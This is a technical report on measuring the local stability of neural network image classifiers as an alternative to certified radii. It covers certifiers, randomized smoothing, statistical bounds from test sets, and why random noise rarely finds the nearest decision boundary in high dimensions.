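# Measured Local Stability on Test Inputs as an Alternative to Certified Radii

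## What local stability and a certified radius are

A classifier is a function that assigns every input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is locally stable, or locally robust, at an input if small changes to that input leave the assigned class unchanged. Neural networks often lack this property. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbations too faint to see or hear that still change a trained network's output. Anyone who wants to use such a network in a car or a clinic has reason to ask how much an input can change before the prediction does.

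There are two ways to find out whether small changes to an input alter a network's prediction. One is to prove, for a particular input, that no change below some size alters the prediction; the proven size is a certified radius. The other is to take a sample of inputs like those the network will receive, disturb them before deployment, and record whether the predictions change. Measurement usually takes much less computation and works on any model that someone can run. It gives an estimate rather than a proof, and how much that matters depends on how the estimate will be used.

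### Norms, balls and three distances

For each input x, a neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. A wide margin does not by itself show that a prediction is stable, because the margin is a difference between scores, while stability concerns distance between inputs.

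Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for computing the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single coordinate (for an image, any single pixel value). Under ℓ2, it is the ordinary Euclidean length, and under ℓ1, it is the sum of the absolute changes. The choice of norm greatly affects which changes a limit allows. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every pixel shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 restricts the combined change across all pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that it allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000.

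The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier F as stable at x for radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in this ball, that is, every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The stability radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. Papers also call it the critical epsilon, robustness radius or decision boundary distance.

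For most networks nobody can compute the stability radius, so researchers bracket it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the two sides. A certified radius is a proven lower bound. An attack distance, the distance to the closest label-changing input that some search has found, is an upper bound:

certified radius ≤ stability radius ≤ attack distance

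Upper and lower bounds on the stability radius need different evidence. One label-changing input at distance 0.08 shows that the radius is at most 0.08, and anyone can check it by running the model once. A certified radius of 0.03 is a lower bound, so it must hold for all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance. A search that finds no label-changing input doesn't establish a lower bound, because it may have missed one.

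In a second paper from the same year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computed all three distances for a toy network, two layers of 20 neurons, that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Under the ℓ∞ norm, averaged over 100 images, they fall like this:

```
0                0.031                      0.078 0.081
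|------------------|---------------------------|--|--------->  distance from the input
               certified               stability  attack
                radius                    radius  distance
```

For each image, the team picked a wrong class at random and measured the distance to that class, so the distance to the nearest label change of any kind may be smaller. On this network, the attack's upper bound was about 4% above the true distance, while the certified lower bound was only 40% of it. Without an exact solver, nobody could have known which bound was loose.

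A certifier is a program that produces such proofs. It is sound if it never labels an unstable point stable, and complete if, given enough time, it also recognises every stable point. An incomplete certifier may return "unknown" for a stable point, so its failure to certify a point is not evidence of instability.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an infinite stability radius everywhere. Researchers therefore usually count the points that are both correct and stable. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and a certifier proves stable at a chosen radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly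 and continues to classify correctly under a fixed set of attacks at that radius.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

A two-class linear classifier predicts one class where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat, so the ℓ2 stability radius has a closed form:

stability radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) classes this as an exact certificate, both sound and complete, at least in arithmetic without rounding.

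With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 − 5 = 5 and ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the stability radius is 1. The nearest boundary point is in the direction opposite to w, at (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 0. An attack that changes only the first coordinate reaches the boundary at (0.33, 1), a distance of 1.67. This is a valid attack distance, but it is two thirds longer than the stability radius. A certified radius of 0.5 would also be valid, but it is only half the stability radius.

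The radius depends on the norm, so a stability radius is meaningful only when its norm is stated. Under ℓ∞, both coordinates can change by the full radius, so the divisor becomes |3| + |4| = 7 and the radius shrinks to 0.71. Under ℓ1, the most effective perturbation changes only the second coordinate, so the divisor is 4 and the radius grows to 1.25.

Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score from 5 to 50, but the boundary does not move and the radius is still 1. A large score alone is therefore not evidence of stability, which depends on the score divided by the steepest rate at which it can fall.

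### Three routes to a certificate

**Exact solvers and bound propagation.** Most verification work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive value through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether a label change exists. An exact solver works through the combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to split on a unit's state only when it has to, but n units can still mean 2ⁿ cases. The solver gives a yes or no for one ε at a time, and bisection on ε then narrows down the stability radius.

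Bound propagation avoids the case splits. It starts from the perturbation ball and computes, layer by layer, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input to each unit. If both limits have the same sign, the unit's state is fixed. If l is negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues enclose the ReLU function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 0.75 and the lines are 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. At y = 0 the unit's true output is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to 0.75. After the last layer, the procedure checks whether the predicted class's score still exceeds the rival's in the worst case, and a binary search finds the largest ε for which it does. On the toy networks this ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver, but the gap between the lines lowered the certificate to 0.031.

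**The Lipschitz argument.** A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the predicted class leads by some margin, and that lead cannot shrink faster than a known rate, then margin divided by rate is a distance within which the prediction is safe. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, introduced lower bounds of this kind for individual inputs. In the ℓ2 version that Brau and colleagues give, L bounds the change in the whole vector of logits, and

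certified radius = logit margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because the leading logit can fall while the runner-up rises, which closes the gap faster than either movement alone. In the linear example, the lead is 5 and shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the argument gives the exact radius of 1.

L is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but the slack in each layer's constant multiplies too. Weng and colleagues tried this on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. With two layers, the product bound certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, compared with 0.031 from bound propagation. With three layers, the radii were 0.00007 and 0.022. The usual remedy is to build the network from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train it to produce wide margins. Computing a certificate then takes a single run of the model. This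 does little for a network already trained in the ordinary way, and Mangal and colleagues note that standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound.

**Randomized smoothing.** This method treats the original model f as a black box. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, run f, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often. If f gives that class with probability p greater than one half, Cohen and colleagues proved that g's prediction is constant within the ℓ2 radius

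R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.84 and about 2 at p = 0.977. (A slightly larger radius is available to anyone who also bounds the runner-up's probability.) The proof asks which model f, among all those with the observed p, would suffer most when x moves by δ. The answer is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that model the probability of the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

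In the linear example with σ = 0.5, the noisy score is normally distributed around 5 with standard deviation 0.5 · 5 = 2.5, so it is positive with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The formula then gives R = 0.5 · 2 = 1, which is again the true radius.

For a linear model, f and g are the same, but for a neural network they differ, and the certificate applies to g. The original model may have a label-changing input very close to x, in a region so thin that random noise almost never lands there. Such a region barely affects p, so R stays large. If a company certifies g but ships f, the certificate does not cover its product. The two models can also differ in accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right on 67% of unperturbed images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.

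### Why certificates are costly

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Their version shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right state for every ReLU unit, since linear programming can solve the rest quickly once those states are fixed. They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

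Verification is also hard for narrow networks if they can be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks that are four units wide and take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. It shows that deciding whether such a network's output is at least one half for every input is coNP-complete. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for claims that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a matching result for width-four networks and notes that this "for every input" question is the one complete verifiers answer.

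These are worst-case results. Practical instances are often easier, but they still take substantial computation. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 verification competition in which leading tools could need five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of the inputs for one small image network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same tradeoff between complete verifiers, which use a search that is exponential in the worst case, and incomplete ones, which give up completeness to use a polynomial relaxation instead.

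The relaxation makes the certified radius smaller. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), certified radii for MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distances. Some of that gap could come from the attack missing closer adversarial examples. However, Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons).

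Smoothing avoids this kind of hardness but requires many model runs per input. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method counts votes among noisy copies and takes a lower confidence limit. Certifying a large radius requires showing that p is very close to 1, which takes many samples. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per input, which took 15 seconds for each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take a billion model runs and about 42 hours. For ImageNet, the team certified a subsample of 500 images.

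Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. This is worthwhile where a somewhat smaller radius is enough. They also point out that developers must repeat the estimation whenever they update the model.

### Two choices that people often confuse

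One choice is between worst-case and random perturbations. A worst-case analysis determines whether any change within the ball alters the prediction. A random analysis finds the probability that a perturbation drawn from a fixed distribution alters it, called the flip probability. In the linear example, the stability radius is 1 and the flip probability under noise with σ = 0.5 is 2.3%. Both figures are correct, but neither can replace the other. Brau and colleagues note that label-changing perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

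The other choice concerns timing. An offline measurement runs on a fixed test set before deployment and describes the model's behaviour over a population of inputs. An inference-time check runs on each input in use, and the model declines to answer when the check fails. Every combination of the two choices exists:

| | Offline, on a test set | At inference, on each input |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case** | Verified or empirical robust accuracy | Certify the input or decline to answer |
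| **Random** | Flip probability on test points | Vote over noisy copies; decline if the vote is close |

Randomized smoothing causes much of the confusion between local stability and certified radii because it uses random noise but gives a worst-case guarantee. It uses the noise to compute the smoothed classifier g, and the guarantee covers every perturbation of g's input up to size R, including those an adversary chooses.

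A certifier run at inference can show that an attack has not changed the model's label. Suppose an attacker has shifted an input by at most ε before it reaches the model. The original then lies within ε of the input that arrives, so if the certifier proves the model stable over that radius, the model would have given the original the same label. Mangal and colleagues stress that an empirical check at inference does not support this conclusion. They add that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can exploit failures to make the model less useful. Speed also matters at inference, since a certifier that takes two minutes per image may be tolerable offline but is useless in a moving car.

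### What "in-distribution" requires of a test set

An offline figure describes future inputs only if the test points are in-distribution, meaning they are held-out inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Each part of this definition rules out something people do in practice.

"Held-out" excludes the training data and any data developers used to choose between models or tune a threshold. "Independently" rules out counting a thousand consecutive video frames as a thousand test points, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. "The same distribution" is the hardest condition to meet. Seferis and colleagues require the points for certification to come from within the operational design domain, a term engineers of driving systems use for the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A benchmark such as CIFAR-10 meets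 the definition only for a product whose users supply the kind of images the benchmark's creators collected. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its old test set is no longer in-distribution once the scanner arrives.

The requirement applies to the centres of the perturbation balls, not to the perturbed inputs around them. Cohen and colleagues remark that clean images and images with Gaussian noise have virtually no overlap when σ is moderately high. Accuracy on clean test points therefore does not show how a classifier behaves a short distance away from them, so stability must be measured separately.

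## What measuring on test points can prove

A certificate covers one input, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier wants to know how it will handle future inputs, including those an attacker has altered. Mangal and colleagues prove separate theorems, with quite different guarantees, for post-training certification, which measures verified robust accuracy on a held-out dataset, and for inference-time certification, which checks every input the classifier receives in use.

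### Accuracy under any bounded attacker

The post-training theorem concerns inputs x drawn from a distribution D, each with a true label F\*(x). An attacker sees x and adds a perturbation δ of size at most ε, by any rule at all, including a random one. The model F then classifies x + δ. For every such attacker,

verified robust accuracy on D ≤ accuracy on the attacked inputs

Both sides are probabilities over the whole distribution. The proof takes three steps.

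1. The model is right on an attacked input when F(x + δ) = F\*(x + δ). Assume that the true label is constant within ε of every real input. Then F\*(x + δ) = F\*(x), and the model is right exactly when F(x + δ) = F\*(x).
2. No rule can hurt the model more than picking the worst δ in the ball for each x. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least the probability that F(x + δ) = F\*(x) for every δ in the ball.
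3. If the model classifies x correctly and a sound certifier proves it stable, every δ in the ball leaves the output at F\*(x). All such points meet the condition in step 2, so their share cannot exceed that probability.

The theorem is printed with a strict inequality, but the proof supports only "at most". Both sides equal 100% for a classifier that is right and provably stable everywhere.

A model with a verified robust accuracy of 60% will be right at least 60% of the time, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Empirical robust accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the attacks that someone ran.

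Step 3 needs a certifier that is sound for the model as it actually runs, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that leading verifiers do not cover every deployment environment. Step 1 needs the assumption about true labels, which Mangal and colleagues call mild. They cite *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured how far apart differently labelled images lie under the ℓ∞ norm.

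| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, so the balls around two training images with different labels never overlap. (For the last two datasets, this holds after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images.) But these distances cover only the collected images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full distribution may not be separated in the same way. The distances also don't show how a person would label an image partway between two classes.

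The assumption that every image in the ball has the same label sometimes fails when people look at the images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 and altered images within that radius to make people read a different digit. The model's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the images made by an automated method and 12% of those made by hand. The model's certificates were valid, but they guaranteed the original label on images that now showed something else. The table gives some indication of this problem, since 2 × 0.4 is more than the separation of 0.737, which means that some balls with different labels overlap at this radius.

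A radius of 0.4 is unusually large. At the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study of the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that a highly robust model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images, and from those labels the team judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed their original class. So the true label can become unclear or change within 8/255 for about 7% of the test set, even though the nearest images of different classes are 0.212 apart. The model got all of these images wrong, so a sound certifier would not have counted them, and they do not invalidate the lower bound.

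Without the assumption, steps 2 and 3 still prove that the model gives x + δ the true label of x at a rate no lower than the verified robust accuracy. The only claim lost is that this label is correct for x + δ.

### What a passed check shows at inference

By the inference-time theorem, an input x that passes a certified check at radius ε is not an adversarial example. The unperturbed input lies within ε of x, so the model gives both the same label.

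Here, "not an adversarial example" means only that the attacker has not changed the label, which can still be wrong. The theorem covers only changes within the norm bound, and Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that larger but still imperceptible changes can produce a wrong label with a certificate.

An empirical check replaces the certifier with an attack that searches for a label change around the arriving input. If someone has manipulated that input to change its label, the original input lies within ε and has a different label, so the search could find it. But the search may miss it, and an attacker who knows the check can look for inputs where the search fails. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the label matches the original's or that it is correct.

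Published results give a reason to distrust such checks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a very slow classifier that is robust at ε/2. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. None of the detector papers claimed such a breakthrough, and later re-evaluations broke many of the detectors.

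Tramèr's converse result connects stability measured on test points to a stability check at inference time. Suppose a model is correct and stable within radius ε/2 of x, and it refuses any arriving input that fails a stability check at the same radius. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and the altered input is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint gets the right label because the model is stable at x, and the altered input gets the same label if it passes the check. Verified robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs for which an attacker who can move the input by up to ε can force a refusal but never a wrong answer.

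*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that every defence built on local stability checks, even one with a complete certifier, rejects some inputs that the model classifies consistently with every valid input nearby. Attackers can push inputs into that region to make the system refuse to answer. If the model is stable out to r + ε around the original input, then by the triangle inequality an attacker with budget ε cannot make a complete check at radius r fail. A developer who wants to know how often the system will still answer under attack should therefore measure stability at r + ε, a stricter test than the system's own check at r.

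### From test points to the whole distribution

The post-training theorem is about a probability over D, and a test set only estimates it. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for the missing step. If the n test points are independent draws from D and the model was fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the test set,

true rate ≥ measured rate − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

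For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3.0. With 1,000 points the subtracted term is 0.039, so if the measured rate is 60%, the true rate is at least 56.1%. With 10,000 points the term is 0.012 and the bound is about 58.8%. Halving the term takes four times as many points.

The inequality works for any yes-or-no property of a test point, whatever the size of the model, the number of pixels or the shape of the distribution. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the two-sided version, with ln(2/α), to extend per-example certificates against random perturbations to a whole population. Using that version here would lower the 56.1% to 55.7%.

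Hoeffding's inequality ignores the measured rate, which makes it simple but loose when failures are rare. The Beta distribution gives an exact limit. As *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) sets out, if S of N independent trials show an event, the upper confidence limit on its probability is the (1 − α) quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S. For 400 failures in 1,000 points, this raises the lower bound on the success rate from 56.1% to 57.4%. For no failures in 1,000 points, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

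Certificates from randomized smoothing also need a correction because each has a small probability of being false. The same work describes the usual one, which divides the permitted failure probability by the number of test points and classes so that all the bounds hold at once.

This arithmetic is simple, but researchers rarely report it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found no confidence interval in any of them.

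The resulting guarantee is about a population. A bound of 56.1% does not identify which future inputs are the stable ones, and a certificate at one test point proves nothing about an input outside its ball. (Conformal methods, which use earlier measurements to make statements about the next input, also give guarantees that hold on average over inputs.)

### The error that more test points do not reduce

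Suppose a model is correct and stable on 40% of inputs, correct but unstable on another 40%, and wrong on the rest. Its true robust accuracy is 40%, but an attack that breaks only half of the unstable points will give an empirical robust accuracy of about 60%. With a million test points, Hoeffding's inequality will still give a very tight confidence interval around 60%.

Empirical robust accuracy has two sources of error. Sampling error comes from the choice of test points and shrinks as their number grows. The other error arises when the attack fails to break unstable points, which are then counted as robust. Only a stronger attack reduces this second error. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats accuracy measured under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which stronger attacks tighten.

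Attacks do miss label changes in practice. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared an exact solver with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the model's gradient while staying inside the ball. The solver found label changes that the attack had missed, and the attack missed them on a larger fraction of test points at larger radii. Such misses can also distort published results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) recounts that evaluations of 13 defences overestimated their robustness, although guidelines for proper evaluation already existed when the defences appeared.

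Incomplete certifiers err in the other direction, because they fail to prove some stable points stable. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) uses both measurements to bound the true robust accuracy, which lies between the certified share of inputs and the share that survives attack. In the paper's MNIST example, one certifier alone proved 22% of inputs stable, and first running another that needs less compute raised the total to 36%. The upper bound was 48%, and testing more points would not have closed the 12-point gap.

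The certifier's error is the safer one, though, because relying on its 36% makes someone too pessimistic, while relying on the 48% may lead them to promise stability that does not exist.

### Bounding the misses with an exact solver

An attack-based measurement can still give a valid lower bound if there is a limit on how often the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. The bound below and its worked figures were calculated for this report and are not a published theorem.

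Take n test points. Let E be the share that the model classifies correctly and that survive the attack. Let M be the miss rate, meaning the share of all n points that are correct and survive but are in fact unstable. Every correct and stable point survives any attack, so the share of test points that are truly correct and stable is exactly E − M. Hoeffding's inequality then carries this share over to the distribution:

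true robust accuracy ≥ E − M − √(ln(1/α₁) / 2n)

Finding M requires solving every surviving point exactly, but a random sample is enough to bound it. Once the attack results are final, the evaluator draws m of the n test points at random, with replacement, runs an exact solver on those that survived the attack, and counts the k that are unstable. The Beta limit then gives an upper bound on M that fails with probability at most α₂. The combined bound fails with probability at most α₁ + α₂.

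Suppose 60% of 10,000 points survive, and the solver finds 5 misses among 500 sampled points. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally gives a sampling error of 1.4 points and an upper limit of 2.3 points on the miss rate:

60% − 2.3% − 1.4% = 56.3%

If the solver had found no misses, the limit on M would be 0.7 points and the bound would be 57.9%. About 300 of the 500 sampled points need solving, because the others are already wrong or broken. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 6,000 survivors.

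With 295 of the 500 points correct and stable, the exact answers alone would give a weaker lower bound, 53.5% from Hoeffding's inequality or about 55% from the Beta limit. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) explains the gain in general terms. Its method averages predictions over a large sample, then subtracts their average error on a small sample with trusted answers. The width of the interval depends mostly on how much the errors vary, and a good predictor's errors vary far less than the quantity it predicts. Applied to 10,000 attacked points and a separate 500 with exact answers, at the rates above, the formula gives 59% ± 1.3 points, compared with ± 4.3 from the exact answers alone. The Beta limit is the safer choice here because the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with only five misses and useless with none.

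If the attack is bad, combining its results with the exact sample can give a wider interval than the exact sample alone. This happens, for example, when 60% of points survive the attack but only 5% are stable, because the attack's misses then vary more than stability does. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the attack results.

The subset has to be random. Picking points the solver handles quickly would bias M, probably downwards, since points with nearby label changes may be among the hardest to decide. If the solver runs out of time on a point, counting it as a miss keeps the bound valid. Developers may tune the attack freely on the test points, because any label change it finds is real, but they have to stop before drawing the subset. The network must also be small enough for an exact solver to finish on most of the sampled points. Otherwise,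 too many points time out and the bound becomes too low to be useful.

### What breaks the guarantee

Every bound above applies to the distribution that supplied the test points. If deployment differs from it by a total variation distance of γ (the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event), the true rate can fall by up to γ. A shift of 0.05 could lower 56.1% to 51.1%. This distance is hard to measure for images, and more convenient measures of similarity can mislead. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested smoothed classifiers on kinds of image absent from training. Certified accuracy carried over best to photographs, which were the least similar to the training data according to two standard similarity scores. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proves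 a separate guarantee for models that randomize their input, covering shifts of bounded size such as changes of colour or brightness. For other shifts, the practical solution is to collect a new test set.

Suppose a team trains ten models, measures all of them on the same 1,000 test points and ships the best. If the team fixed the ten in advance, it can correct for the selection by replacing α with α/10, which lowers the bound for a measured 60% from 56.1% to 54.9%. This correction no longer works if each result influences the next model. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes the alternative of using a fresh test set at every step and notes how much data that takes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) puts the possible bias after k adaptive choices at about √(k/n), which is 10 percentage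 points for k = 10 and n = 1,000. The bias on popular benchmarks has been much smaller, which the paper attributes to successive models making similar predictions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an algorithm for reusing a test set safely.

The evidence that test results carry over to new inputs is weaker for stability than for accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed and counted how many of 100 test inputs a verifier could certify for each. They then compared the counts on the first 50 inputs with those on the other 50. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On images of Martian frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Part of this weakness may be sampling noise, since each half has only 50 inputs, but a team that picked its best seed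 on such a test set would have little reason to expect that seed to keep its advantage on new inputs.

The attacker in the post-training theorem has to perturb whatever input D supplies, but many real attackers can choose the photograph or file they start from. If the model is correct and stable on 60% of inputs, the chance that it is correct and stable on all ten of ten independent draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of the time, the attacker has at least one input that the model already gets wrong or that some small change will make it get wrong. Even if the model is correct and stable on 99% of inputs, an attacker who draws a hundred will fail to find such an input only 37% of the time. The inference-time theorem does not have this weakness, because it holds for each input separately and does not involve a distribution.

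## Why random noise rarely finds the nearest label change

Anyone who can run a model can estimate a flip probability by adding random noise to an input many times and counting how often the label changes. But for inputs with thousands of coordinates, such as images, the label can stay the same on thousands of noisy copies even though a far smaller change in the right direction would alter it.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

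A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives d = 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Suppose the decision boundary near an image x is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from x, so the stability radius is 1. The test adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to every coordinate.

The squared length of the noise is the sum of 3,072 squared terms that average 0.0625 each, so it is about 192. The typical length is therefore √192 = σ√d ≈ 13.9, with a standard deviation of only about 0.18 across draws. Nearly every noisy copy lies close to a sphere of radius 13.9 around x, almost fourteen times as far from x as the boundary is.

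Despite this, most copies stay on the original side. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings an input closer to it, and in that one direction the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.25, whatever the value of d. Crossing the boundary takes a movement of 1, or four standard deviations:

flip probability = Φ(−1/0.25) = Φ(−4) ≈ 0.0000317

Each noisy copy has about a 1 in 31,500 chance of flipping the label, so 1,000 copies show no flip 97% of the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise typically shifts each pixel by 64 of 255 brightness steps. The worst-case change, spread evenly over the image, would shift each pixel by fewer than 5 steps.

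*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) shows that the same formula holds approximately for non-Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates. The movement towards the boundary is then a sum of many small independent terms, which is close to normal provided that a few terms don't dominate. The paper also found that estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took about 10,000 samples per image to settle. In the example here, 10,000 samples would still include no flip 73% of the time, and about 95,000 would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

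### The √d relation

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far an input must move along a randomly chosen line before its label changes. For a flat boundary at distance r, the answer is r/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the line and the shortest path to the boundary. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and its cosine is typically about 1/√d. Therefore

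length needed in a random direction ≈ √d × stability radius

With d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so if the worst-case change has length 1, a random change must typically have length about 55 to cross the boundary. The noise in the example is a quarter of that length, so it crosses only when its cosine is at least four times the typical size, which gives the 4 in Φ(−4).

The factor √d gives a scale but doesn't predict the length precisely for each direction. In this example, for one random direction and one pair of classes, the theorem guarantees only a 90% probability that the length is between 17 and 1,830.

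Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who chooses the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only ten times the stability radius, so noise that is mostly random but slightly adversarial can be much more dangerous than purely random noise.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the result needs a curvature condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side, and use the side with the smaller ball. Let R be the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, and define the curvature as κ = 1/R. The condition is

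κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on the failure probability that the theorem allows. If this holds for every rival class whose boundary is close enough to matter, the √(d/m) relation survives with slightly wider constants. With m = 250 and d = 3,072, ζ is about 1.3 and R must be at least 80 times r. For a single random direction, ζ is above 1,000 and R must be about 17 million times r.

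That requirement is very strict, though it is sufficient rather than necessary. Instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different classes met.

They also tested the relation directly on 1,000 images for each of four networks. They compared the smallest label-changing perturbation they could find in a random subspace with √(d/m) times the smallest they could find anywhere. The ratio of the first to the second averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and subspace size. This is good evidence for the semi-random relation but only indirect evidence for single random directions, because the smallest subspaces tested had d/100 dimensions.

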